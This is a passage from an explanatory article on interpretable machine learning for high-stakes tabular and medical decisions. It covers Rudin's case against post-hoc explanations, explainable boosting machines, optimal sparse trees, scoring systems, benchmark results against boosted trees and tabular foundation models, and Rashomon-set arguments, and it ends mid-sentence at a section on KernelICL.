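# Scaling interpretable learning architectures to safety-relevant real-world tasks

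## What is an interpretable learning architecture, and what does a demonstration leave untested?

An interpretable learning architecture is a design for a machine learning system whose computation a person can follow from input to output. A machine learning system finds patterns in past data and uses them to predict or decide. Many of the most accurate ones, especially deep neural networks, spread what they learn over millions or billions of numerical weights, and nobody can read the reason for a single decision from those weights. Researchers call such a system a black box. Interest in interpretable designs has grown as hospitals, lenders, courts and operators of machinery have started using learned models for decisions in which an error can damage someone's health or deprive them of money or liberty. Most of the newer designs were first demonstrated on small or clean tasks, and it is an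 open question how much of what those demonstrations show also holds for hospital records, loan files or a moving vehicle.

### Terms

A model is interpretable by design when a person can read the computation that produces its output. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, puts the weight on constraint: the designer restricts the form of the model until it is useful to someone or respects something known about the domain, such as a risk that may only rise with age. One example from criminal justice is short enough to give whole. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anybody with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. An algorithm called CORELS found these rules in data from Florida by minimising

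fraction of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

With λ set at 0.01, a further rule stays in the list only if it removes at least one percentage point of error.

To produce a post-hoc explanation, a developer trains an opaque model and then applies a separate method to explain it. The method may fit a simpler model to the opaque model's outputs, or it may produce a saliency map, a heat map of the pixels that most influenced how an image was classified.

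A learned model is traceable when someone can follow each output back through identifiable parts to its inputs or its training data. One example is a bird classifier that compares a patch of a new photograph with a stored patch from a training photograph. Traceability is also a formal requirement in the certification of safety-critical machinery. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, describes tools for tracing the outputs of language models. One of them, OLMoTrace, looks for training text that matches stretches of the output word for word, though a match does not prove that the passage caused the output.

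An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computes, so changing the factor it names changes the output as the explanation implies. Rudin reproduces a points table for the risk of arrest within three years of release, in which being 18 to 24 at release adds one point. A total of 1 means a risk of 50.0 percent, and a total of 0 means 26.9 percent. If someone's only point comes from their age, "young at release" is a faithful explanation of the 50.0 percent, because the table would give the same person 26.9 percent if they were 30 at release.

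### The main families

Decision trees and rule lists reach an answer through a few if-then questions. Scoring systems add a few whole-number points and convert the total to a risk, as criminologists did by hand in 1928 to predict parole violations. An additive model sums separate functions, one for each input or pair of inputs, and a reader can plot each one. Prototype networks classify an image by its similarity to learned examples or parts of examples. A concept bottleneck first predicts named concepts, such as "bone spur" and "narrowed joint", and computes a diagnosis from those alone. Sparse networks are neural networks trained with nearly all weights at zero, so that the circuit behind a given behaviour is small enough to study. In control problems, the model is a policy that maps the observed state of a system to an action, and a readable policy is a short program or tree.

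These families differ in how much of the model a person can read. A five-line points table is readable in full, but a prototype network is readable only near its output. This is because the designers add the prototype layer to the end of an otherwise conventional network, which still determines what counts as similar.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that developers should build readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. She reasons that a completely faithful explanation of an opaque model would be the same model in readable form, so nobody would need the original. An explanation that still needs the original must therefore differ from it in some cases, and the person reading it cannot tell whether the case at hand is one of them. For example, an explanation model that agrees with the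 original 90 percent of the time is wrong about it the other 10 percent.

Agreement on outputs is not enough either, because two models can give the same answers using different inputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the fitted model depended on race, and alleged that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS appears to be nonlinear and may not use race beyond its correlation with age and criminal history. If so, the fitted model described a trend in the scores rather than how COMPAS computes them. Saliency maps show which parts of an image a network used, but not how it used them. For one photograph of a husky, the maps supporting "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" looked essentially the same.

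This reasoning applies most strongly to explanations meant to stand in for the whole model. A narrower statement about an opaque model can be exactly true. For example, anyone with access to the model can check the claim "With $1,000 less debt you would have qualified for the loan" by rerunning the model with that change. Rudin objects to such statements on practical grounds, because they do not help a decision-maker who has to combine the score with facts outside the database. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and a judge who does not know this cannot sensibly correct for it.

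High stakes change the choice of model because mistakes do more harm. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), a tutorial that Rudin co-wrote, points out that machine learning developed around handwriting recognition, image labelling and online advertising, where a wrong answer does little harm. In a high-stakes decision, even one false negative may be unacceptable. Readable models also take more effort to build, since they require domain experts and involve harder optimisation problems, and Rudin accepts that effort only where the consequences of a flawed model would be worse.

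None of this would settle the matter if readable models were much less accurate. Rudin argues that they often are not, based on the Rashomon set, which is all models of a given class that predict almost as well as the best one. Finite, noisy data cannot single out one best model, so the set is often large, and a large and varied set probably contains a simple model. The argument does not show how hard that model is to find. In AIhub's interview *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (2026), Rudin reports proofs that simple models match complex ones under general conditions of noise. She accepts black boxes for some uses, such as advertising, or outlining organs in scans when a person corrects the outline afterwards. She says that "we currently have no idea how to make" large language models interpretable, because nobody has settled what interpretability would mean for them.

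### The reply from accuracy

The most serious answer to Rudin comes from medicine. If an opaque model detects more disease than a readable one, choosing the readable one harms patients. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, which reviews the arguments on both sides, quotes the point that a less sensitive or less specific test "can result in avoidable morbidity and mortality". Doctors already prescribe drugs whose mechanism nobody knows, provided trials show they work. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, adds in the University of Toronto's *A recipe to save lives* that people recognise a handwritten number without being able to explain how they did it. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* calls this position the "Validation View", which holds that the more accurate and reliable a tool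 has proved, the less it needs to be explained. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* considers the same reply even for decisions to withdraw treatment, where a lack of transparency is a common cause of dispute.

Two counterarguments deserve weight. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* argues that the comparison with drugs is misleading, because medicine demands different levels of understanding for different tools. For example, only specialists may operate a radiography machine, because it can fail in ways that someone has to control. The second, which *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* also records, is that an accurate output does not treat a patient unless a clinician acts on it, and people respond differently to an algorithm's output than to their own judgement or a colleague's.

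Suppose that 500 of 10,000 patients are ill, and that an opaque model finds 450 of them and a readable model finds 440. The readable model makes up the ten-patient difference only if clinicians who can read it catch at least ten more of its misses than clinicians using the opaque model catch of that model's misses, without raising too many false alarms. Deciding between the two sides therefore requires measuring the accuracy gap on the same patients, preferably at hospitals that supplied none of the training data, and then measuring how well clinicians do with each model. The readable model has to be one that somebody tried hard to build. One of Rudin's policy proposals would help by requiring organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

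A gap measured on a fixed dataset can also be misleading. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, algorithms differed by at most 1 percent on any fixed version of the data, and the larger gains came from reading the models and repairing the records. In Quanta Magazine's *The Computer Scientist Peering Inside AI’s Black Boxes*, she recalls that engineers at the power company noticed one model relied on the number of neutral cables. They said it should not, and the team found a flaw in the database. This is a single project described by the person who ran it, so it does not show that readability improves results in general.

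### Modelleyen, a system at the demonstration stage

Rule lists and scoring systems have long histories of use, but newer architectures usually have little more than a proof of concept. *A Proposal for Networks Capable of Continual Learning* (Erden and Faltings, 2025) describes one such architecture, Modelleyen, which is designed to learn new things without overwriting old ones. Neural networks are known to struggle with this. Modelleyen builds explicit units and changes them one observation at a time, without revisiting any observation or using gradients to adjust weights in the direction that reduces an error.

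Each unit links a set of conditions to a result. Suppose Y occurs when X0 is on and X2 is off. A unit learns that rule as follows.

| Observation | Change to the unit | Resulting rule for Y |
|---|---|---|
| X0 and X1 on, Y occurs | A new unit lists everything active | X0 and X1 |
| X0 on without X1, Y occurs | X1 drops out | X0 |
| X0, X2 and X3 on, Y does not occur | X2 and X3 enter as suppressors | X0, with neither X2 nor X3 |
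| X0 and X2 on without X3, Y does not occur | X3 drops out | X0 and not X2 |

The system generates variation by including too much in its first guess, then selects by pruning it. When a unit has repeated exceptions that its own conditions cannot explain, the system creates more units to predict when the first one holds. Chains of these units can express complicated logic.

Modelleyen's protection against forgetting comes from pruning. For a unit that computes f(Σwᵢxᵢ + b), a change in weights preserves the response to an old input x if ΣΔwᵢxᵢ + Δb = 0. Gradient training does not store the old x, so nothing enforces this equality. In Modelleyen, any positive condition that survives pruning was active in every case the unit has matched. The unit's connections therefore hold the information needed to preserve those matches, and deleting a condition cannot undo them. Deletion can make the unit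 match cases it should not, as in the third row of the table, and the suppressors are meant to handle those cases.

Erden and Faltings first tested the system in an artificial environment with two cells, a handful of possible states, twenty actions and a goal. An agent planned its actions from the learned model while the rules of the environment changed. In the slowest version of the environment, it needed an average of 45.6 steps to reach the goal while learning. When it returned to that version after two others, with learning switched off, it needed 10.4 steps, compared with 275.9 for random actions. They then added two states that switched on at random and were irrelevant to the task. The agent now needed 121.7 steps on its return, even with a statistical filter meant to screen out chance relationships. The averages come from five trials with widely varying results, but a twelvefold slowdown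 from two irrelevant variables is a reason for caution about applying the system to a hospital database.

An extension of the system handles images by turning each picture into a graph of the points where a shape's outline changes direction. It then prunes these graphs instead of lists. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits that conventional networks classify almost perfectly, its accuracy was 85 percent with three of the digits, 60 percent with five and 50 percent with all ten. The test with all ten used ten images per digit. The system retained earlier digits while it learned later ones, whereas ordinary networks trained the same way repeatedly forgot them.

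The paper attributes most of its lost accuracy to features that record only some of the corners in a shape. Matching parts of a learned graph to parts of a new image takes the most computation, which kept the simulations short. A companion paper, *Continually Learning Structured Visual Representations via Network Refinement with Rerelation* (Erden and Faltings, 2025), cites the risks of opaque systems in critical decisions as a motive and offers digit recognition as a proof of concept. Work in this field is typically tested on tasks this far from the ones that motivate it.

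A successor, Erden's (2026) *Multi-Scale Structural Features for Continual, Comprehensible Visual Recognition*, has narrowed it a little. It describes shapes at several scales at once and reaches 87.4 percent on the ten digits and 62 percent on 26 handwritten letters. The paper also traces why the system read a 4 as a 9. The image, a loop over a stem, matched two units for 9 and none of the 21 units for 4, so 9 scored about +10 and 4 about −12. The trace shows that a closed 4 whose crossbar does not stick out has the same change points as a 9, and that more training will not fix the error because the features do not capture the difference.

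### A network that exposes every step

Silva (2026), in *A Symbolic Neural CPU for Quantization-Simulated Writeback and Interpretable Program Execution*, keeps gradient training and makes the network's intermediate steps visible. The network imitates a simple processor. At each step it receives an instruction and selects one of eight named operations, such as ADD or XOR. It applies the operation to two registers (small stores of numbers) and writes the result to a third. All other registers stay unchanged. An auditor can check every selected operation and every register against a reference machine. At full precision, the network matched the reference exactly on the main benchmark. A version that rounds each stored result to eight bits followed the correct sequence of operations in programs of 1,000 instructions. It made small numerical errors, which disappeared when the reference machine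 rounded the same way.

That is an unusually strict test of traceability, but it was run under favourable conditions. The part of the network that selects the operation receives the operation's name as an input, so choosing correctly on the main benchmark is close to copying. Hiding the name and making the network rely on stored information exposed the network's limits. Training also requires the correct contents of every register after every step. A simulated machine produces that record automatically, but hospitals keep no comparable record of each correct step towards a diagnosis. Silva presents the work as simulation and makes no claim about physical hardware.

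### The gaps

Size is the first concern, because a system can become too large to read while it is still accurate. Erden's system settles at about 187 units for ten digits and 484 for 26 letters, so the number of units grows slightly more slowly than the number of classes. But in the worst recorded case, a single prediction involved matching 199 of 216 units. Rudin cites an old psychological finding that people can hold about seven items in mind at once. People may therefore be unable to follow the whole system even when each unit can be drawn clearly.

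Demonstration data are also clean. Erden removed about 15 percent of MNIST because the digits had breaks or unexpected loops, and Silva generated every program. By contrast, the New York grid records went back to the 1890s and included free-text repair tickets.

Faithfulness needs its own test even when the explanation is part of the model. In Erden's system, the units' scores add up to the decision, but "a loop over a stem" is a person's description of what a unit matches. Testing that description requires editing the image to open the loop and checking whether the score for 9 falls. When a readable top layer is built on a conventional network, the description can more easily be wrong.

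Whether an explanation helps anyone is a separate question. Erden and Faltings call their learned graphs visually intuitive, but that is their own judgement as the designers. Testing whether the graphs are useful would require other people to perform a task, some with the explanation and some without it.

Another question is how a model handles distribution shift, a difference between its training data and the data it receives in use. Erden moved, turned and resized the test digits and found that small changes reduced performance slightly and larger ones reduced it progressively more. Erden chose those shifts, but in use a model can face shifts that nobody planned. Rudin describes a network for reading chest X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" printed on the image, which reflects the equipment used rather than the state of the patient's lungs. Accuracy on more images from the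 same hospitals would not reveal this dependence, and a change of equipment could break the model.

No benchmark tests how a model behaves in use, because that depends on the people and procedures around it. COMPAS takes more than 130 inputs, which staff enter by hand. If each entry independently has a 1 percent chance of being mistyped, about 73 percent of completed forms will contain at least one error. Such typing errors have sometimes determined whether a defendant got bail.

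## How well do interpretable models do on tables of records?

Most high-stakes decisions start from a table, with one row per patient, borrower or defendant and one column per measurement. Tables suit interpretable models because their columns have names people understand. A reader can judge a curve for age or a rule about earlier arrests, but not a curve for a single pixel. On many tables the best interpretable models perform nearly as well as opaque ones, and on others they fall well short. How developers fit the interpretable models explains part of that difference.

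### Explainable boosting machines

An explainable boosting machine (EBM) is an additive model whose curves come from boosting, a method that builds a predictor out of many small corrections. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, it has the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ).

The left side is the log-odds of the outcome, which is 0 at a probability of 50 percent. Adding 0.7 to the log-odds roughly doubles the odds. On the right, β₀ is a baseline, and each fⱼ is a curve for one input. Each fⱼₖ is a function of one selected pair of inputs, and a reader can view it as a heat map.

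The algorithm first sorts each input's values into bins, such as narrow age bands, and sets every curve to zero. It then goes through the inputs one at a time, each time computing the difference between every record's actual outcome (0 or 1) and its current predicted probability. It fits a very small tree to those differences using only that input, shrinks the tree's values by a learning rate, and adds them to the input's curve.

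Suppose an age band holds 100 patients, each with a predicted risk of 20 percent, and 30 of them are ill. The differences add up to 30 − 20 = 10. Dividing by the sum of p(1 − p), which is 16, gives a correction of 0.625 in log-odds. With a learning rate of 0.01, the curve rises by 0.00625 in that band. The algorithm then moves to the next input and repeats the whole cycle until accuracy on held-out records stops improving, often after thousands of rounds.

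Each tree uses a single input, so the trees for any one input add up to a step-shaped curve. The software can throw the trees away and keep the curve without changing any prediction. When two inputs overlap, as weight and waist size do, the small steps help by dividing the effect between them. With large steps, whichever input came first in the cycle would absorb the whole effect.

After fitting the curves for single inputs, the algorithm freezes them and selects pairs of inputs to add. Thirty inputs form 435 pairs, which is too many to plot, so it runs a quick test on each pair. The test splits each input's range at one point, making a table of four cells, and measures how much that table would reduce the remaining error. The algorithm keeps the best few pairs and boosts them in the same cyclic way as the curves. Lou, Caruana and colleagues published this selection method in 2013.

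Here is one prediction from an invented model of readmission to hospital:

−2.0 (baseline) + 0.4 (age 72) + 0.7 (two earlier admissions) − 0.1 (normal sodium) + 0.2 (age and earlier admissions together) = −0.8.

A total of −0.8 gives a risk of 1 / (1 + e^0.8), or 31 percent. If the plots give −0.3 for a patient with no earlier admissions and 0 for the pair, that patient, if otherwise identical, has a total of −2.0 and a risk of 12 percent. A reader can work this out from the plots alone, and researchers who read such curves found that a pneumonia model treated asthma as protective. However, a model with terms only for single inputs and pairs cannot represent an effect that depends on three inputs at once.

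### Optimal sparse trees

Standard software grows a decision tree greedily. It picks the best single question for all the records, then the best question within each branch, and never revises an earlier choice. This can miss simple patterns. Suppose a machine fails when exactly one of two valves is open, and each valve is open half the time, independently of the other. Knowing the state of one valve doesn't help predict failure, so a greedy algorithm has no basis for splitting on either. Yet a tree that checks both valves would predict every failure with only four leaves (the end points where a tree gives its answer).

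An optimal sparse tree is the tree that minimises

share of records misclassified + λ × number of leaves

over all possible trees. This is the CORELS objective with a charge for each leaf instead of each rule.

The search is difficult because there are so many candidate trees. With ten yes-or-no inputs, there are 810 full trees that are two questions deep, about 3.3 million that are three deep and about 19 trillion that are four deep. Real tables allow even more, because every threshold on a numerical column counts as a separate question. Twenty columns with 50 thresholds each give 1,000 questions and about 10^45 full trees of depth four. Finding the smallest accurate tree is also NP-hard. A method that solved every case in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the input's size) would do the same for a large family of other problems, and nobody has found such a method for any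 of them. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, though, so some methods may still work well on the tables people actually have.

The usual approach is branch and bound, which builds trees piece by piece and keeps the best complete tree found so far. For each unfinished tree, the algorithm computes a lower bound, the lowest score that any completion could reach. Suppose the best complete tree scores 0.20. If an unfinished tree needs at least six leaves and its settled leaves already misclassify 15 percent of all records, it cannot score below 0.15 + 6 × 0.01 = 0.21. The algorithm can therefore discard it and every tree that would grow from it.

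Further bounds come from the data and from λ:

- With 1,000 records and λ at 0.01, a leaf with eight errors is not worth splitting. Even a perfect split would save 0.008 and cost 0.01.
- If 40 patients have identical entries in every column and ten of them fell ill, every tree gets at least ten of them wrong.
- "Over 60, then smoker" and "smoker, then over 60" lead to the same group of records, so the algorithm can solve that group once and store the answer.

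McTavish and colleagues (2022) saved more time by first training a boosted ensemble and using its guesses to guide the search in GOSDT, a leading program for finding optimal trees. They limited the search to thresholds that the ensemble uses. They also assumed that a small tree will misclassify whatever the ensemble misclassifies, which raises the lower bounds and lets the algorithm discard candidates earlier. These guesses reportedly cut run time by several orders of magnitude. The guarantee of optimality is weaker, however, because the search may discard the best tree if a small tree could correctly classify some records that the ensemble gets wrong.

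The search still becomes too slow when λ is small, the tree has to be deep, or many thresholds remain after guessing, because the bounds then rule out little of the search space. A search that hits its time limit returns the best tree it has found, without proof that no better one exists.

### Scoring systems

A scoring system looks like the simplest of the three models, but it too requires a search over whole numbers. The underlying method is logistic regression, in which the log-odds are a weighted sum of the inputs. The weights must be small integers, and most of them must be zero. With outcomes coded as yᵢ = +1 or −1, the task is to minimise

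(1/N) Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢsᵢ)) + C × number of inputs with non-zero points,

where sᵢ = b + Σ pointsⱼxᵢⱼ and each input gets a whole number of points, for example from −5 to 5. The first term is small when the scores strongly favour what actually happened. The second makes every extra line in the table pay for itself.

Rudin's arrest table has this form, with a baseline of −1. A total of 0 gives log-odds of −1, which is the 26.9 percent probability in the table. Each point adds 1 to the log-odds, so a total of 1 gives log-odds of 0, or 50 percent, and a total of 2 gives log-odds of 1, or 73.1 percent.

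The shortcut of fitting an ordinary logistic regression and rounding its weights to whole numbers can fail badly. If the fitted weights are 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 1.3, rounding gives 0, 0, 0 and 1, which removes three useful inputs. Someone with all three should have 1.2 added to their log-odds, but the rounded model adds nothing for them. Multiplying the weights by 2.5 before rounding gives 1, 1, 1 and 3, which keeps all four inputs. The conversion to risk must then count each point as 0.4 in log-odds.

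Twenty inputs with eleven possible values each allow about 7 × 10^20 tables, which is too many to try. RiskSLIM, Ustun and Rudin's method, replaces the curved loss with straight pieces that never rise above it and finds the best integer table for that easier problem. It then adds a new piece where the approximation was poor and repeats. When the approximate and true losses meet, the table is provably optimal. A later program, FasterRisk, first searches for good sparse weights and then tries many multipliers before rounding, as in the example above. It is much faster but doesn't prove that its table is the best. Doctors have used a table built with RiskSLIM to estimate the risk of seizures, and lenders' scorecards have much the same format.

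### Which readable model predicts best?

*A Comparative Analysis of Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of interpretable models so far. It covers sixteen methods, nine for regression (predicting a number) and seven for classification. Four algorithms appear in both groups, so only twelve are distinct. The 216 datasets, 137 for regression and 79 for yes-or-no classification, come from a public collection. The researchers tuned every method on every dataset, with up to 50 trials, and trained each final model for at most 300 seconds on one processor core.

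EBMs came first by a clear margin in both regression and classification. In regression, three methods shared second place: polynomial regression with a penalty that removes weak terms, IGANN, which learns additive curves with a neural network, and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula. Linear models, single decision trees and nearest-neighbour prediction came last. In classification, naive Bayes came last, and the methods between it and EBMs performed about equally well.

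The order depended on the kind of data:

| Type of data | Relative performance |
|---|---|
| Close to linear (regression) | Nearly all methods tie, except trees and nearest neighbours, which do worse |
| Strongly curved (regression) | EBMs, IGANN and symbolic regression lead |
| Many records (regression) | Trees and nearest neighbours improve, symbolic regression falls back |
| Many columns (regression) | Linear regression with a sparsity penalty gains, nearest neighbours suffer |
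| Many records or columns (classification) | IGANN improves, GOSDT trees get worse |
| Unequal classes (classification) | GOSDT trees lose most |

GOSDT's trouble with unequal classes is expected given its objective. If 2 percent of patients have a disease, a tree with a single leaf that classifies everyone as healthy is wrong 2 percent of the time. With a penalty λ of 0.01 per leaf, no tree with more than three leaves can beat it, however accurately that tree identifies the sick patients. Developers can give more weight to errors on the rarer class, but they have to choose to do so.

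GOSDT and greedy trees were about equally accurate, with greedy trees slightly ahead. GOSDT's trees were much smaller but took about a hundred times as long to train, so GOSDT's search is useful mainly when a tree has to be small enough to fit on a card. Symbolic regression used all of its allotted time on the regression datasets, which helps explain why it did worse on the larger ones.

Billa and colleagues also tested the models on data that differed from the training data. For regression, they held out one quarter of the range of target values, such as the most expensive houses, and tested on that quarter. Ordinary linear regression and decision trees did worse relative to the other methods, while penalised linear models and nearest neighbours did better. Trees are at a disadvantage here because each leaf predicts an average of training values and so cannot go beyond their range. For classification,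 they changed the share of positive cases in the test data to between half and twice the original share. The differences in performance between methods then shrank, and nearest-neighbour prediction deteriorated most on tables with few rows or many columns.

These are shifts in the target, chosen because they are easy to produce. A new hospital may also measure things differently, treat other kinds of patients or leave different fields blank. The benchmark had few blank fields, because the team deleted columns with more than 30 percent missing values and then deleted every row that still had a gap.

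Settings matter as much as architecture in comparisons like this. An earlier study by IGANN's developers found that it could beat EBMs, especially on small datasets. Billa and colleagues attribute the difference from their own result to the earlier study's EBM settings, which excluded interactions between pairs of features. Leaving out these interactions makes an EBM easier to interpret but weakens its performance.

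The ranking does not account for readability. Billa's team compared model sizes within each family, such as trees or linear models, but found no measure that would work across families. An EBM with 30 curves and a dozen heat maps takes far longer to check than a tree with six leaves. The study also included no scoring systems or opaque models, so it does not show how much performance is lost by choosing a readable model over an opaque one.

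### Comparison with opaque models

*Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven additive models with seven commonly used machine learning models on twenty datasets, in 68,500 runs, and concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability on tabular data. But according to Billa and colleagues, black-box models performed best on 14 of the twenty datasets, though strong additive models were only slightly behind. So a developer who picks an additive model will usually lose some accuracy, but often not much, and on some tables none.

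*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) is a tougher test, a public leaderboard for models that predict from tables. The team examined 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks and kept 51. Most of the rest were duplicates, too small, not really tabular or not real prediction tasks. The first version compared 16 models, including EBMs but no optimal trees or scoring systems. The team tried 200 random settings for most of the models.

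Models on TabArena receive an Elo rating, as chess players do. If model A's rating is D points above model B's, A should have the lower error on a share of datasets equal to

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

A lead of 400 points means winning ten times out of eleven. A rating counts wins and ignores their size, so a model that is always ahead by a hair can have a very high one. TabArena therefore also reports a gap in error. For each dataset this is

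(model's error − best model's error) / model's error,

and the leaderboard gives the average over all datasets. The error is root mean squared error for regression and log loss for outcomes with several classes. For yes-or-no outcomes it is 1 minus the AUC, where the AUC is the chance that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one.

The table below also includes results from 2026. *TabPFN-3* (2026), Prior Labs' report on its own model, gives errors for that model and its main rivals but leaves out EBMs. Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning*, which copied the official leaderboard on 10 June 2026, gives a newer rating for EBMs but no errors. The table shows TabPFN-3 with its default settings and the other models tuned and averaged over several settings.

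| Model | Rating, 2025 | Gap to best, 2025 | Rating, June 2026 | Gap to best, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | – | – | 1673 | 6.9% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1532 | 8.3% | 1433 | 13.6% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 1489 | 7.6% | 1417 | 13.2% |
| EBM | 1292 | 14.4% | 1272 | not given |
| Linear or logistic regression | 919 | 30.6% | 962 | not given |

Gaps are comparable only within one column. LightGBM's gap grew from 8.3 to 13.6 percent because newer models lowered the best error on many datasets, which would also have widened the gap for EBMs.

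In the 2025 results, LightGBM's lead of 240 points means that it beat EBMs on about four datasets in five. The gaps in error imply that an EBM's error was typically about 7 percent higher than LightGBM's, so most of LightGBM's wins were modest. In June 2026, LightGBM led EBMs by 161 points, which corresponds to wins on about 72 percent of datasets. TabPFN-3 led EBMs by 401 points, or about ten wins for every loss. Neither Prior Labs nor Codesota gives a 2026 gap in error for EBMs. Combining the 2025 and 2026 figures, with LightGBM as the common reference, suggests that an EBM's error is about 15 percent higher than TabPFN-3's, but this is a rough estimate from averages.

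Tuning accounts for much of the difference between EBMs and boosted trees. With default settings in 2025, EBMs had a rating of 1202 and LightGBM 1206. Tuning and averaging raised LightGBM's rating by 326 points and EBMs' by 90. The comparison did not disadvantage EBMs. Their developers supplied the range of settings to try, and Erickson and colleagues note that a few EBM runs went over the one-hour limit, which helped EBMs' results. A tuned EBM without the final averaging had a rating of 1236 and a gap of 15.0 percent. These figures are the better guide for anyone who wants a single set of curves, because a weighted average of several EBMs' probabilities is generally not additive in log-odds.

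Averages over 51 datasets hide the most useful fact, which is how much the result varies from one table to another. These are some of the 2025 scores for individual datasets, again after tuning and averaging:

| Task | Measure | Linear | EBM | LightGBM | CatBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome after a heart attack | log loss, lower is better | 0.589 | 0.445 | 0.453 | 0.451 |
| Credit card default | AUC, higher is better | 0.745 | 0.784 | 0.785 | 0.785 |
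| Customers leaving a company | AUC, higher is better | 0.816 | 0.924 | 0.920 | 0.922 |
| Strength of concrete | error, lower is better | 8.150 | 4.371 | 4.212 | 4.209 |
| Airline passengers' satisfaction | AUC, higher is better | 0.965 | 0.986 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| Noise from an aircraft wing section | error, lower is better | 4.743 | 1.935 | 1.451 | 1.330 |

On the first three tasks, the choice between an EBM and boosted trees hardly matters, since the differences are smaller than the variation between random splits of the data. A linear model does clearly worse on all three, so the EBM's curves do improve its predictions. On the wing data, CatBoost's error is 31 percent lower than the EBM's, and an earlier version of TabPFN had an even lower error of 1.074. On the airline data, the EBM's AUC falls short of 1 by 0.014, almost three times the boosted trees' shortfall of 0.005.

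### Foundation models for tables

TabPFN-3 is a tabular foundation model, a newer kind of neural network that its developers train once on a huge number of datasets, all synthetic in TabPFN-3's case. A user then gives it a whole training table and some new rows, and it predicts the missing outcomes without further training. Prior Labs reports a median fitting time of 2.31 seconds per 1,000 records on a graphics processor. A full search over settings took 417 seconds for LightGBM, on ordinary processors, and 1,332 seconds for EBMs in the 2025 runs.

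Newer models have already overtaken TabPFN-3. Kalelioğlu's *Tabular Models Benchmark*, an October 2026 comparison of 13 models on 19 datasets, rates TabPFN-3 at 961, its successor TabPFN-3.5 at 1363, and LimiX-2 highest at 1503. These ratings use a different scale from TabArena's, and the comparison has no EBMs. Relying on such a small benchmark is risky, since it ranks logistic regression, at 554, above XGBoost, a boosted-tree program that easily beats logistic regression on TabArena.

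The lead of foundation models depends on how researchers split the data. TabArena splits records at random, so the test rows come from the same pool as the training rows, which is not the case in many real tasks. *Beyond IID* gives the example of two analysts with the same table of transactions. One looks for past fraud in the existing records, so a random split suits her task. The other wants to stop fraud as it happens, so he must train on earlier transactions and test on later ones. A model for use in new hospitals needs a third kind of split, which puts all of a hospital's patients in either the training data or the test data.

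*Beyond IID* (2026) compares 11 models on 142 datasets, using all three kinds of split. Foundation models led on small tables and random splits and stayed competitive on splits by time, for tables of up to 100,000 rows. On grouped data, such as records from unseen hospitals or countries, tuned boosted trees and conventional neural networks beat foundation models. Some of the researchers work at Prior Labs, so they were reporting a weakness in the kind of model their own company makes. Foundation models also fell behind on very large tables, but the study tested TabPFN-2.6, not TabPFN-3. In Prior Labs' own tests on 13 datasets with 100,000 to a million rows, TabPFN-3 beat boosted trees that had eight hours of tuning.

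The 11 models did not include EBMs, so how EBMs compare on grouped data remains open. This is the most relevant open question for a hospital that wants to adopt a model developed elsewhere.

### Why a simple model can match a complex one

Rudin's argument from the Rashomon set may explain the near-ties on heart attacks, card default and departing customers. In symbols, for a class of models F whose best member is f*, the set contains every model f in F with

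loss(f) ≤ loss(f*) + ε,

where ε is the loss in accuracy that the user is willing to accept.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2022) used the Rashomon set to argue that simple, accurate models often exist. Suppose a large class of complex models contains a smaller class of simple ones, and every complex model is within some distance r of a simple one. If the Rashomon set contains a ball of radius r, then at least one simple model lies in that ball and therefore in the Rashomon set, so its loss is within ε of the best.

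Noise in the recorded outcomes enlarges the set of models that perform nearly as well as the best one. Suppose one model is wrong in 5 percent of cases and another in 8 percent. If careless data entry flips each recorded outcome at random with a probability of 20 percent, a model with true error e will disagree with the records in 0.2 + 0.6e of cases, so the two models' measured error rates become 23.0 and 24.8 percent. The difference shrinks from 3 points to 1.8, and a user who accepts an error rate up to 2 points above the best can now choose either model. Medical and financial outcomes also depend on many factors missing from the records, which has a similar effect.

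Simple models also have an advantage when data are scarce, because a small class offers fewer chances of fitting the training records by luck. For a class with M models and n records, the training error of every model is within

√((ln M + ln 40) / 2n)

of its true error, with a probability of at least 95 percent. Take all points tables that use five of 20 inputs, with a baseline and weights from −5 to 5. There are about 27 billion of them, yet with 10,000 records the bound is only 3.7 percentage points. With 1,000 records it is about 12 points. Such bounds are usually pessimistic, but no comparable guarantee of this simple kind exists for a class with unlimited room to fit.

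The argument fails when the Rashomon set is small, as it is if outcomes follow almost exactly from the inputs. A model must then get the interactions between inputs right to be in the set. This probably explains the result on the wing data, where noise depends on several physical quantities together and measurements are precise. The argument can also fail because none of the simple models is accurate enough to be in the set, as would happen if the inputs were raw pixels and each rule could refer to only one pixel.

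A large Rashomon set also has a drawback, because two models that are each wrong about 20 percent of people can disagree about as many as 40 percent of them. Nobody can then tell from the data which model is right about a given person, or which inputs the decision should rest on. A hospital can choose a model that its doctors find sensible. But even if that model gives a patient a perfectly faithful explanation, an equally accurate model might have given the patient a different decision and a different explanation.

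### A foundation model with a readable last step

KernelICL tries to keep the accuracy of a foundation model while making part of it readable. It leaves most of the network alone and replaces the last step with a weighted average of the training labels:

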